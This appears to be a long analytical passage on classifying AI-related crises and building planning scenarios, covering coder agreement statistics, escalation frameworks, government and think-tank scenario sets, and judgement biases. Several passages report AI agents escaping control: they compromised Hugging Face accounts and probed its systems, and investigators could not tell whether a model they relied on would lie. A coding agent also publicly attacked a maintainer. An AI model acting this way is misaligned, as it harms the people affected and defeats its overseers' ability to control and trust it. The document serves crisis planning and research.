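Cascading failure has the clearest process of the three, and it can do serious harm before society reacts. For example, if hospitals depend on a model that fails, patients could die before anyone protests or passes a law. Classifying the failure as only a trigger would lead planners to focus on the protest instead of the harm to patients.

Stix and colleagues' experience counts against sorting by mechanism in general. They grouped their scenarios by outcome because most contained several mechanisms, often cascading, which they found largely impossible to separate consistently. Real incidents may be easier to sort because they leave logs and witnesses, while the scenarios were stories written by many authors with different aims. A team sorting real events by mechanism should still expect some of the same difficulty.

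Loss of control and cascading failure can therefore reasonably be called mechanisms, and both can also trigger a social crisis. Misuse is still a practical class because police have to look for a culprit, but the coder should also record the process involved, such as extortion or sabotage.

### Mixed cases

Suppose three events need codes. In the first, an AI agent escapes and does damage, but the public stays calm. In the second, an agent escapes and riots follow. In the third, criminals use AI to attack a payment system, and riots follow.

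One method is to put the classes in a fixed order and use the first that fits, as the earliest-category rule for omnicide does. If loss of control and misuse come before backlash, the events count as two cases of loss of control, one of misuse and none of backlash. Each event has exactly one label, so the totals are easy to compare, but they don't show that two of the events involved riots. If backlash came first, the totals would include the riots but not their causes.

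Coders could instead give each event every label that applies. The three events would then get five labels: two for loss of control, one for misuse and two for backlash. The riots now appear in the count, but a careless reader could think there were five crises. The labels also don't show what came first. For example, an agent might have escaped because protesters had occupied the building where staff were monitoring it.

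If each event gets separate labels for trigger and process, the quiet escape has a test as its trigger and loss of control as its process. Both riots have backlash as their process, but loss of control triggered one and misuse triggered the other. Assigning two labels takes more work and gives coders more chances to disagree. If coders agree on 80 percent of triggers and 80 percent of processes, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on both labels for only 64 percent of events.

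Using two labels is worth the extra work in crisis planning because they often point to different responders. It also makes the argument over mechanisms and triggers less important, since loss of control can appear in either column. A fixed order still helps when one label is ambiguous, as with the minister who takes over an AI company's computers during a border crisis.

### Measuring agreement between coders

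Two coders who work independently will agree on some events by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of events on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

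Suppose two coders sort 40 events. Each puts 16 under loss of control, 12 under misuse, 8 under backlash and 4 under interstate conflict, though not always the same ones. If they had assigned these labels at random, both would choose loss of control for a given event with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding the other classes gives

*p*ₑ = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30

In fact they agree on 30 of the 40 events, so *p*ₒ is 0.75 and

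*κ* = (0.75 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.64

The coders achieved 64 percent of the possible improvement over chance agreement. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed calling agreement at this level "substantial", although they admitted that their dividing lines were arbitrary. With only 40 events, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 45 to 83 percent.

Raw agreement can mislead when one class is very common. Suppose two coders each put 36 of 40 events under loss of control and 4 under misuse, and they agree on 36 of the events. They agree 90 percent of the time, but chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.44.

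A good kappa doesn't make a typology useful. Critch and Russell's example of a worthless taxonomy, based on prime-numbered days, would get a perfect score. The disagreements are often more informative than the score. If all ten disagreements in the first example were between loss of control and misuse, the team would know which exclusion to rewrite.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) give one classification for each of the ten AI incidents they examined, and acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of them differently. Like Slattery and colleagues, they did not test whether independent coders would agree. The 0.64 in the example is not a result from real AI incidents.

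### When information is missing

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether the criteria for escalating an AI incident, meaning for referring it to a higher level of response, would catch the incidents that matter. Their own framework asks eight questions:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as many exclude military uses?
3. Does it call for immediate escalation, because AI assisted with a weapon of mass destruction, someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or the developer lost control?
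4. Does it share a cause with earlier incidents?
5. What harm has it done, and how severe is the harm?
6. Has it spread across borders?
7. Is there permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. Was it a near miss that exposed a wider weakness?

The answers led to international escalation for five of the ten incidents, a lower-level alert for two and no international response for three. The framework worked well for sudden, severe events, such as a state-sponsored spying campaign that used AI.

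One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI. Under the framework, missing information was therefore a reason to do nothing. Another discarded case involved military targeting, which existing rules exclude. Excluding it may suit an incident-reporting law, but a planner concerned with interstate conflict would lose some of the most relevant events.

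Gomez and colleagues trace many of the problems to missing data. A developer may see its model helping with a weapon but never learn whether anyone built it, while the people who could see the harm know nothing about the model. Developers also have little incentive to report what they see. If one user spreads attempts across several companies' models, no single company can see the pattern, so the companies would need to share data. Even shared data would not always be enough. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered a Russian influence campaign that AI companies' own records would not have revealed.

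Gomez and colleagues also criticise existing laws. California's SB 53 generally doesn't require a developer to report an incident, even the theft of a model's weights, until it causes actual harm. They also find that SB 53 and the EU AI Act treat incidents one at a time, so they can miss harm that builds up. For example, the image generator of the AI model Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour at its peak, but any one image might have seemed too minor to escalate.

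Their treatment of that case is not fully consistent. Escalation on grounds of severity requires Level 4 on a five-level scale. They report that the images reached only Level 3 in each category of harm, but still count the case as escalated because of its overall scale. They recognise that the framework has no method for adding up different kinds of harm. Other assessors could reasonably have reached a different result.

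Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Treating this as an incident would keep an alarm on permanently, but no alarm would ever sound if the rule required a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues suggest the method banks use for fraud, which is to establish a normal level of losses and act when they rise abnormally. Planners could use it to notice when a gradual harm is becoming a crisis, once they have enough data to know what is normal.

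The framework leaves out intent because responders can rarely determine it at first. That makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but misuse, loss of control and interstate conflict differ mainly in whose intent was behind the event. In one of the ten incidents, an AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work. Nobody had identified the agent's operator, so a person classifying the incident couldn't tell whether the agent had escaped control or was following instructions.

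The South Korean bank attacks posed the same problem. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that by 8 October the security firm CrowdStrike had pointed to a possible Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money. Later that month, the authorities detected about 4.4 million probes of the financial system from North Korean internet addresses. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean IP addresses linked to 4.4 million attempts* reports no confirmed breach from these probes and notes that attackers can route traffic through other places. "Misuse, attacker unknown" is therefore a better code than "interstate conflict", but a coder should be ready to change it.

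The reported size of an event can also change. By 28 October, the number of affected Korean financial firms had reached 20, and KB Kookmin Bank had raised its count of affected people from 119 to 2,210, according to The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026). A team that coded severity in the first week would have understated the bank's count by a factor of almost 19.

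Investigators of the July breach had more access than most outsiders but worked under tight limits. Two staff members of the research non-profit METR and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms and restricted the investigators to the week of the attack. They relied heavily on one of the models involved in the hacking to search the records, and were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

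An independent researcher later found that the agents had compromised two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the company's systems as early as 13 May, although there was no evidence that this earlier attempt succeeded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public. The May activity matters when coders judge whether OpenAI could readily stop its agents. Shutting them down may have been simple once someone noticed, but OpenAI had about two months to do so before the July attack. Coders should therefore date each entry, mark what they don't know as unknown, and revisit the entry when new evidence appears.

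## Building scenarios from the classes

To turn a class of past events into a scenario for a future one, planners have to add details. A backlash scenario, for example, should specify who is angry, how much their city depends on AI, and what the government can do about it. Planners can develop these details by combining the possible outcomes of two uncertainties, by combining many factors and discarding the combinations that make no sense, or by following a chain of events from one class to the next.

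### Crossing two uncertainties

A team picks the two uncertainties that matter most to its decisions, gives each of them two values, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, names two suitable uncertainties. CFG's *The future of AI* distinguishes fast progress, driven by AI that automates AI research, from gradual progress. It also distinguishes a world with one dominant developer from a world with several competitors. A crisis planner could match each combination with a class:

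| | One dominant developer | Several competing developers |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Insider seizure, because no rival can match the developer's systems | Loss of control, because developers skip tests to keep up |
| Gradual progress | Cascading failure, because many services depend on one supplier | Misuse, because criminals can choose among many cheap models |

These matches are only illustrations, and backlash could occur in any of the four cells. A team can produce a table like this in a morning, so the procedure suits people who are new to scenario planning or have little time.

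A table that crosses two uncertainties also has weaknesses. Wack's team at Shell found that crossing two obvious uncertainties gave managers obvious advice. The two uncertainties should also be fairly independent. If fast progress helps the leader pull further ahead, as Davidson and colleagues expect, a team writing a scenario with fast progress and many competitors has to explain why the leader didn't pull ahead. A team can also easily forget anything the table leaves out. For example, all four scenarios might assume that the United States and China are on bad terms.

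CFG uses the two variables mainly to help readers navigate its scenarios, which it built by combining nine factors. There are five scenarios, rather than the four that two variables would give, and each has two endings.

### Combining many factors

Morphological analysis is a way of working through such combinations systematically. Suppose a team chooses five factors:

- progress in AI capabilities: slow, steady or fast
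- control of the most capable models: one developer, a few or many
- free downloads of those models: yes or no
- the first crisis: insider seizure, backlash, loss of control or misuse
- relations between the United States and China: cooperative or hostile

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 144 combinations. The team doesn't have to read all of them, because it can compare the values two at a time and ask whether they could occur together. Progress and control have 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, progress and downloads have 3 × 2 = 6, and so on. The ten pairs of factors give

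9 + 6 + 12 + 6 + 6 + 12 + 6 + 8 + 4 + 8 = 77

judgements. The saving is modest here but grows quickly. Ten factors with three values each would have 59,049 combinations and only 405 pairs of values.

Suppose the team rejects three of the 77 pairs. One developer can't control the most capable models if anyone can download them, which removes 24 combinations. The team also thinks that fast progress would leave few competitors, which removes 16, and that slow progress would not give a plotter enough help to seize power, which removes 12. Two combinations contain both the first and the third of these pairs, so the team discards 24 + 16 + 12 − 2 = 50 and keeps 94. It then groups similar combinations and writes stories for a few of them.

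The rule about downloads removes a contradiction, but the other two are guesses. The one about slow progress is risky because a president who already commands the police may need little help from AI. A team should record which exclusions are guesses so that it can restore those combinations later.

CFG began with 25 factors, kept nine, and treated each as either happening or not, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It screened triplets of values as well as pairs, because three values can be incompatible even when each pair is compatible. For instance, CFG ruled out combining a developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors with an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there is an international safety agreement. The exception makes sense because an agreement could put an international consortium in front. But a Chinese company could also be in front, which would satisfy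 both of CFG's definitions without any agreement.

CFG discarded other combinations for practical reasons. One was a scenario in which powerful downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse. CFG didn't consider this unlikely, but misuse mattered more to policymakers and CFG wanted to keep the set small. Readers therefore can't treat the remaining scenarios as a representative sample of what could happen. CFG also rejected an arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. This is doubtful, since governments can race towards a capability they expect but don't yet have.

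CFG left public backlash out of the nine factors, treating it as an "upstream" influence on other factors. It defined backlash as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. Protests still occur in CFG's stories, but the procedure doesn't vary them systematically. Planners who worry about backlash would have to make it a factor, as in the example of 144 combinations.

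Kilian, Ventura and Bailey applied a similar approach to AI in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (2022). They asked experts in the public and private sectors to rate the likelihood and impact of different conditions. The experts were less certain about a single powerful AI agent than about a world with many agents. Such ratings can help a team choose among the combinations that remain after screening, but they are opinions about conditions and don't show how one event would lead to another.

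Morphological analysis suits an organisation that has several important uncertainties and plenty of time. CFG's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025 and consulted 20 experts. Planners with less time could sample combinations along the declared axes and write scenarios only for those.

### The British government's five worlds

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, combined workshops with morphological analysis. In 2023 it consulted more than 70 experts and identified five critical uncertainties. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts chose the five they considered most diverse and informative.

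The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) updates that set. The office separated job losses from AI adoption, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. It also added a scenario with new themes, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

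| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are relative to what seems plausible in 2030. A capability score of 1 still means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a security score of 5 still allows some malicious use. Six uncertainties, each scored on a five-point scale, have 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, so the five scenarios cover very few of them. The office doesn't estimate how likely any of the five is.

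These scenarios describe worlds in which a crisis might happen, and planners have to add the crisis. In Transformation Economy, for example, unemployment has reached recession levels and there are large protests against AI. These are initial conditions in Mayntz's sense. The scenario doesn't specify what would turn a protest into a blockade, or who would have to decide quickly how to respond.

The office left out any intervention by the British government so that departments could test their own policies. But a crisis consists largely of such interventions and people's reactions to them, as when a harsh police response brings out more protesters. The office therefore recommends a separate exercise in which a department introduces a shock, such as a failed policy or an unexpected event, and considers whether it would make some of the worlds more likely.

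In 2026 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, drew up a simpler set of four trajectories, in which AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A planner can compare these with measured progress more easily than the British worlds. However, capability alone would not separate two of the British worlds, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Both score 3 on capability, but Augmented Growth scores 5 on global cooperation and Transformation Economy scores 1, a difference that would matter greatly in a conflict between states.

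### Backlash in five worlds

A planner can place one class in every world and see whether the same response would work. For example, the plan might be to calm the public by suspending AI in public services for 30 days after a serious incident. The descriptions of public mood below come from the Government Office for Science, and the rest is illustrative.

| World | Public mood | Possible backlash | Likely result of a suspension |
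|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Considerable opposition, and populist parties campaign against AI | Election upsets, and refusals to use AI in schools, hospitals and courts | Feasible, because AI has little autonomy and staff still do most of the work |
| Open Frontier | Mixed | Anger after a cyberattack, with no single company to blame | Limited, because attackers can keep using the models they have downloaded |
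| Augmented Growth | Fairly high trust, with worries about energy, jobs and inequality | Local disputes over data centres, or a sudden loss of trust after a failure | New complaints from patients who have come to rely on AI |
| Transformation Economy | Bitterly divided between winners and the unemployed | A national movement, with AI as the decisive political issue | Very disruptive, because few people remain who can take the work back |
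| Take-Off | Strong hostility in parts of the population, and mass protests | Large demonstrations by people with little left to withhold | Possibly impossible, because an AI system that resists control runs critical services |

Opposition to AI is considerable in Slow Burn, where AI is least capable, and public trust is fairly high in Augmented Growth, where transformed public services have won people over, so opposition doesn't simply rise with capability. Workers in Slow Burn could still strike effectively, but most have kept their jobs and have less reason to. In Take-Off, millions have a grievance but little bargaining power, because employers no longer need them.

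The comparison also suggests keeping enough trained staff to run hospitals and benefit offices without AI for a month. This would make a suspension realistic in Augmented Growth and perhaps in Transformation Economy. It would not help with the downloaded models in Open Frontier, so the government would also need stronger cyber defences.

Choosing only some of the scenarios can hide such problems. The Department of Health and Social Care treated advanced AI as a given when it adapted the scenarios for its own strategy, so it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That was reasonable for long-term planning, but a hospital preparing for an emergency would also want Open Frontier, where attackers generally outpace defenders even though AI progress has slowed.

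### A chain from a cyberattack to a rift between states

A chain gives the order of events in a crisis, while worlds give the background. To build a chain, planners choose a class for the first event, write down its outcome, and look for another class of event that this outcome could trigger. Chains suit organisations that have to rehearse decisions and hand responsibility to each other, such as a water company, a police force and a foreign ministry.

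Suppose criminals use a publicly downloadable Chinese AI model to break into the software that runs the pumps of forty American water utilities. For five days, 600,000 people have no safe tap water. In one town, a resident films a data centre still cooling its servers with water from its own wells. Neighbours block the gates, and police disperse them with tear gas. Within a week, crowds have surrounded data centres in nine states.

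Congress passes an emergency law twelve days later. It gives American cloud companies 72 hours to stop running Chinese models anywhere in the world. South Korea forbids the same companies from switching the models off, because Korean hospitals depend on them. China calls the law an attack on its industry and stops exporting gallium to the United States.

The chain starts with misuse and continues through backlash and regulatory fragmentation to interstate conflict. The law counts as fragmentation because a company can't obey both governments, and the conflicting orders create an emergency of their own. Each link depends on conditions that somebody could change:

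| Link | What it needs | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| From attack to revolt | People blame AI companies and see that others are ready to act | Bottled water on the first day, a credible account of the attack, and restraint by the police |
| From revolt to law | Politicians fear delay more than they fear a mistake | A draft that experts have already examined, or a law that expires after 60 days |
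| From law to rift | The law reaches into other countries, whose governments learn of it from the news | An exemption for hospitals, and calls to Seoul and Beijing before the vote |

The attack at the start is plausible. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed an open letter in August warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Hospitals and water treatment plants were among the likely targets. Some signatories, including Microsoft, sell cyber defences, so they benefit if people take the warning seriously.

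The law in this example, a ban on Chinese models, would probably miss some of the AI use it is meant to stop. In the attacks on South Korean banks, a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal customer data, but asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help finding places to sell it. The ban would not have covered the use of Claude Code, and it would still have caused the dispute with China.

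One of CFG's ten endings, "Decentralised mayhem", has similar events in a different order. In December 2027, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful downloadable model. Ransomware then disables retailers, transport companies and local governments. The public turns against the whole AI sector, including companies that had kept their best models closed, and angry crowds protest in major capitals. Relations between the major powers deteriorate as governments ignore attacks on their rivals. After attackers compromise thousands of American servers, the authorities shut down the infected systems, which causes billions of dollars in further damage.

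In CFG's scenario, the rift between states thus comes before the hurried law, and the law brings the rivals closer on one issue, as the United States, the EU and China all ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This resembles the convergence that Chatham House considers possible after a shared disaster. A planner should therefore write an alternative for each step. After the water attack, the public might stay calm, Congress might only hold hearings, or the affected governments might agree on a common rule.

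Planners can also run the same chain in several of the British worlds. In Open Frontier, tensions are already high and Chinese models are the standard choice outside the United States and Europe, so a ban would affect many countries at once. In Augmented Growth, allied governments share safety standards and would already have a forum in which to discuss a ban, so the last link is much easier to break.

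### How companies and governments have rehearsed

Rehearsals of AI crises began with technical failures. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes the first joint exercise in which American officials, AI companies and security firms practised responding to a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants concluded that they would need a different playbook than for an ordinary hack.

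By October 2026, top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were also privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event, including how the public would react, according to the Axios report *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months.

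The first three links of their story match the invented chain: an attack, a public and political revolt, and then legislation. Curi mentions no rift between states. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain ground in the midterm elections and then try to shut down AI quickly. They also expected obstacles. Members of Congress might not understand the technology, a slowdown could hurt an economy that relies on building data centres, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

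Curi's account relies heavily on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios but said it doesn't treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Her report is good evidence that companies take this chain seriously, but weak evidence that it is likely.

The companies' preparations also serve their own interests. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. A draft prepared in advance could prevent a careless law, but politicians might not have time to notice which parts favour the company that wrote it. Legislators could reduce this risk by asking independent experts to prepare alternatives now. One law that might be passed quickly is a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI. It has support in both parties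 and from part of the industry, although experts doubt that anyone could switch off every system.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a game in which backlash against AI leads to interstate conflict. In the game, China uses a coordinated influence campaign to exploit Americans' grievances about AI, including job losses and safety, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven two-hour sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the senior members of the US National Security Council, and notetakers recorded the discussions on a standard form.

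The players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. They expected diplomatic, economic and cyber measures to be too weak or too slow. State and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommends faster sharing of information, a designated leader for campaigns that cross state borders, and joint procedures with allies for identifying an attacker.

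The most useful finding for a typology is that attribution is difficult. A blockade outside a data centre could come from local anger, a foreign operation, or local anger that a foreign government has encouraged. Police would handle the first, but the other two would also require intelligence agencies. If officials treat genuine protesters as foreign agents, they may confirm the distrust that led people to protest.

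Some of the other findings are less well supported. RAND reports that the hostile messages succeeded because their audiences already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. But the participants were playing senior officials, and no members of the public took part, so this is better read as the players' explanation of the scenario they were given. Seven games with the same scenario also can't show how often foreign governments would exploit unrest, or whether the players would have found the same gaps in a different crisis.

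RAND ran another 26 games, on loss of control, across five scenarios. This design is better suited to finding general weaknesses. If players in all five scenarios fail to identify who has the authority to shut down a system, the problem probably doesn't come from the details of one scenario.

### Disasters with no dominant mechanism

In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that an AI disaster may come from many interacting failures, with no single dominant mechanism. If he is right, planners who prepare for one class at a time could be unprepared for such a disaster even after covering every class.

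Using chains answers part of this argument because planners don't have to identify a dominant mechanism. In the water example, they don't have to decide whether the criminals, the police or Congress contributed most to the rift with China. They only need to find a link that somebody can break. Bottled water and a calmer police response might have prevented everything that followed, although neither has anything to do with AI or foreign policy.

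Breaking one link prevents the outcome only if events can reach it by a single route. While crowds were gathering at the data centres, an American official might have accused Beijing of ordering the attack, and China might have prepared for retaliation. Calming the crowds would not then have prevented the rift. The crises could also need the same people at the same time. Experts would have to restore the pumps, answer questions from Congress and help diplomats identify the attacker. Drawing the chain as a single line hides both problems, so planners should add the other routes and rehearse two links at once.

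Planners can't write down every possibility, since seven classes give 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 chains of four different classes, before counting branches. But they can look for steps that recur in many chains, such as a false accusation or the failure of a supplier that everyone uses. Protecting against such a step is worthwhile even if the disaster unfolds in a way nobody imagined. If disasters kept arising from new combinations with no recurring steps, spare staff, backup systems and clear authority to make quick decisions would be more useful than another set of scenarios.

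Hobbhahn's argument is hard to test by looking back, because investigators can find many contributing causes for almost any disaster. Silicon Valley Bank's failure had several, but it still happened through a bank run. A better test would give several analysts the same past disasters and ask each separately which step, if prevented, would have averted the disaster. If they often agreed, that would support planning by mechanism. Stix and colleagues had difficulty separating the mechanisms in their scenarios, which suggests that analysts might often disagree, though real disasters leave better evidence than imagined ones.

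## Estimating how likely each class is

A planner who has mapped a chain of events from a cyberattack to a rift between states must decide how much to spend on breaking it. That decision depends partly on how likely each link is. Few AI-related crises have happened, so most estimates come from judgement. Psychologists have found that such judgements depend on which possibilities people are shown and how finely those possibilities are divided. A typology determines both, so it can affect the estimates.

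### Missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested what happens when a list is incomplete. They gave college students a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked them to divide 100 failed starts among the branches, which included "all other problems". One group saw the full tree. Two other groups saw trees from which the researchers had removed three branches. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers:

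| Branch | Full tree (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |

If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have raised "all other problems" to 46.8 percent in the first pruned tree and 61.1 percent in the second. Instead they gave most of the missing branches' share to the branches still shown. In a follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

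Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience made the same mistake. Those given the pruned tree put 21.5 percent under "all other problems", while the answers of those given the full tree implied 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share to "other" and students with the same pruned tree only 16 percent. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

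Suppose a planning team in early 2026 had listed the four social classes and "any other AI-related crisis". On this evidence, the team would have put too little probability on "other", which included the escape of OpenAI's agents. It might also have underestimated the chance of any crisis. This is a good reason to have a complete set of classes, though a plain list could be just as complete.

Adding classes can also distort estimates of how likely each one is. *Fault Trees* reports that people judged a branch of car problems more important when it was presented as two branches, even though the problems were the same.

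### How detail raises an estimate

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description *A* has some support *s*(*A*), meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that *A* is true and not its alternative *B* is

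*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

When someone unpacks *A* into its components, people think of more evidence for it, so its support usually grows. In one experiment, one group put the chance that an American death had a natural cause at 58 percent. Another group judged the components separately and gave 22 percent to heart disease, 18 percent to cancer and 33 percent to other natural causes, a total of 73 percent.

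The same could happen with interstate conflict. If a planner's support is 2 for "a war over AI" and 8 for "no such war", the planner will put the chance of war at 20 percent. If a colleague then describes three ways the war could start, and support for war rises to 3, the estimate becomes 3 / (3 + 8), or about 27 percent, although nobody has learned anything about either government. Describing how peace might last would lower the estimate again. If that raised support for "no such war" to 10, the estimate would be 3 / (3 + 10), or about 23 percent.

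A more detailed description sometimes gives the better estimate. The health statistics in Slovic and colleagues' chapter imply that disease caused about 92 percent of American deaths, so the people who judged the components came closer. Detail can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them dwell on ones that rarely happen. For wars over AI, a planner has no statistics to check which of these has occurred.

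A planner can at least break both sides down in equal detail and ask for frequencies. Tversky and Koehler found that the summed estimates for the components exceeded the estimate for the whole by less when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. A planner may therefore get better estimates by asking "In how many of 100 countries like this one would workers block a data centre next year?" than by asking "How likely is a blockade?"

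Classes also differ in how easily people can picture them. Slovic and colleagues report that two American newspapers carried about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People wrongly thought homicide was more common than death from diabetes or stomach cancer. Rogue agents and armed drones make better stories than two incompatible court orders, so planners' colleagues are likely to overestimate the probability of loss of control and insider seizure relative to regulatory fragmentation. The newspapers might have followed public opinion instead of shaping it, but in either case memorable events are a biased sample for estimating how often each class occurs.

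### The pull of an even split

The number of classes affects the estimates even when people understand every class. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people's estimates lean towards an equal probability for every event on the list, an effect they call partition dependence. They attribute it to people starting from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed event the same probability, and then not adjusting it enough.

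An earlier study by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich shows that a small change in wording can shift probability estimates. People asked whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the week saw two possibilities, yes and no, and leaned towards one in two. When the question was whether the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, people leaned towards one in seven. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* describes a preregistered replication, in which the researchers fixed their criteria in advance. The replication succeeded for most of the questions, though with weaker effects, and did not find consistent support for the rest.

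Suppose a planner assumes that one crisis is coming and divides the probability evenly among the four example classes. Interstate conflict gets 25 percent. The planner then replaces that class with Fearon's three reasons for war: private information, shifting power and an indivisible prize. Three of the six classes are now about interstate conflict, so an even split gives it 50 percent.

Few planners would use a completely even split, but even a partial pull matters. If someone's own evidence suggests 10 percent and they go halfway towards the even split, they will say

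0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 25% = 17.5%

with four classes, and

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%

with six. Someone who wanted a bigger budget for the foreign ministry could get it by dividing up interstate conflict, without saying anything false about China or the United States.

Fox and Clemen tested their account against older explanations of the fault-tree results, such as the idea that people recall a cause more easily when it is listed. These explanations could not fully account for partition dependence, so reminding people of every possibility probably won't remove it.

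In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Traders lose money on bad estimates, but Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) still found partition dependence in market prices (*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*). According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, their evidence came from laboratory experiments, markets with well-informed traders at large financial institutions, and nine years of horse-racing data.

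The easiest check is to give half the team a list of four classes and the other half a list of six. If the first half puts interstate conflict at 18 percent and the second puts it at 30, the estimate depends heavily on the list, and the team should hesitate to base a budget on it. Splitting a class would have the same effect if the team sorted crises by actor or harm instead of mechanism.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

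Scenario planners ask people to imagine several futures in detail, so they should expect the same inflation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this by having specialists on Canada and Japan work through scenarios for those countries' futures (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). The specialists found each scenario more plausible as they considered it, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one, the maximum possible. "Foxes", experts who draw on many ideas, were more susceptible than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, although foxes were the better forecasters overall. Tetlock thought that open-minded people could more easily imagine how each future might come about.

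Dividing such estimates by their total would make them add up to one. If four mutually exclusive scenarios get 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the total is 1.6, and the first falls to 0.375. The division doesn't change the proportions between the estimates, so the scenario that gained most from its vivid details is still rated too high relative to the others.

With classes of crisis, however, a total above one need not be a mistake, because several crises can occur in the same year and one can cause another. Suppose a technical crisis has a probability of 0.30 this year. If it happens, the probability of backlash is 0.5, and if it doesn't, 0.1. The probability of backlash is then

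0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.22

The two classes add up to 0.30 + 0.22 = 0.52, but the probability of at least one crisis is only

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.37

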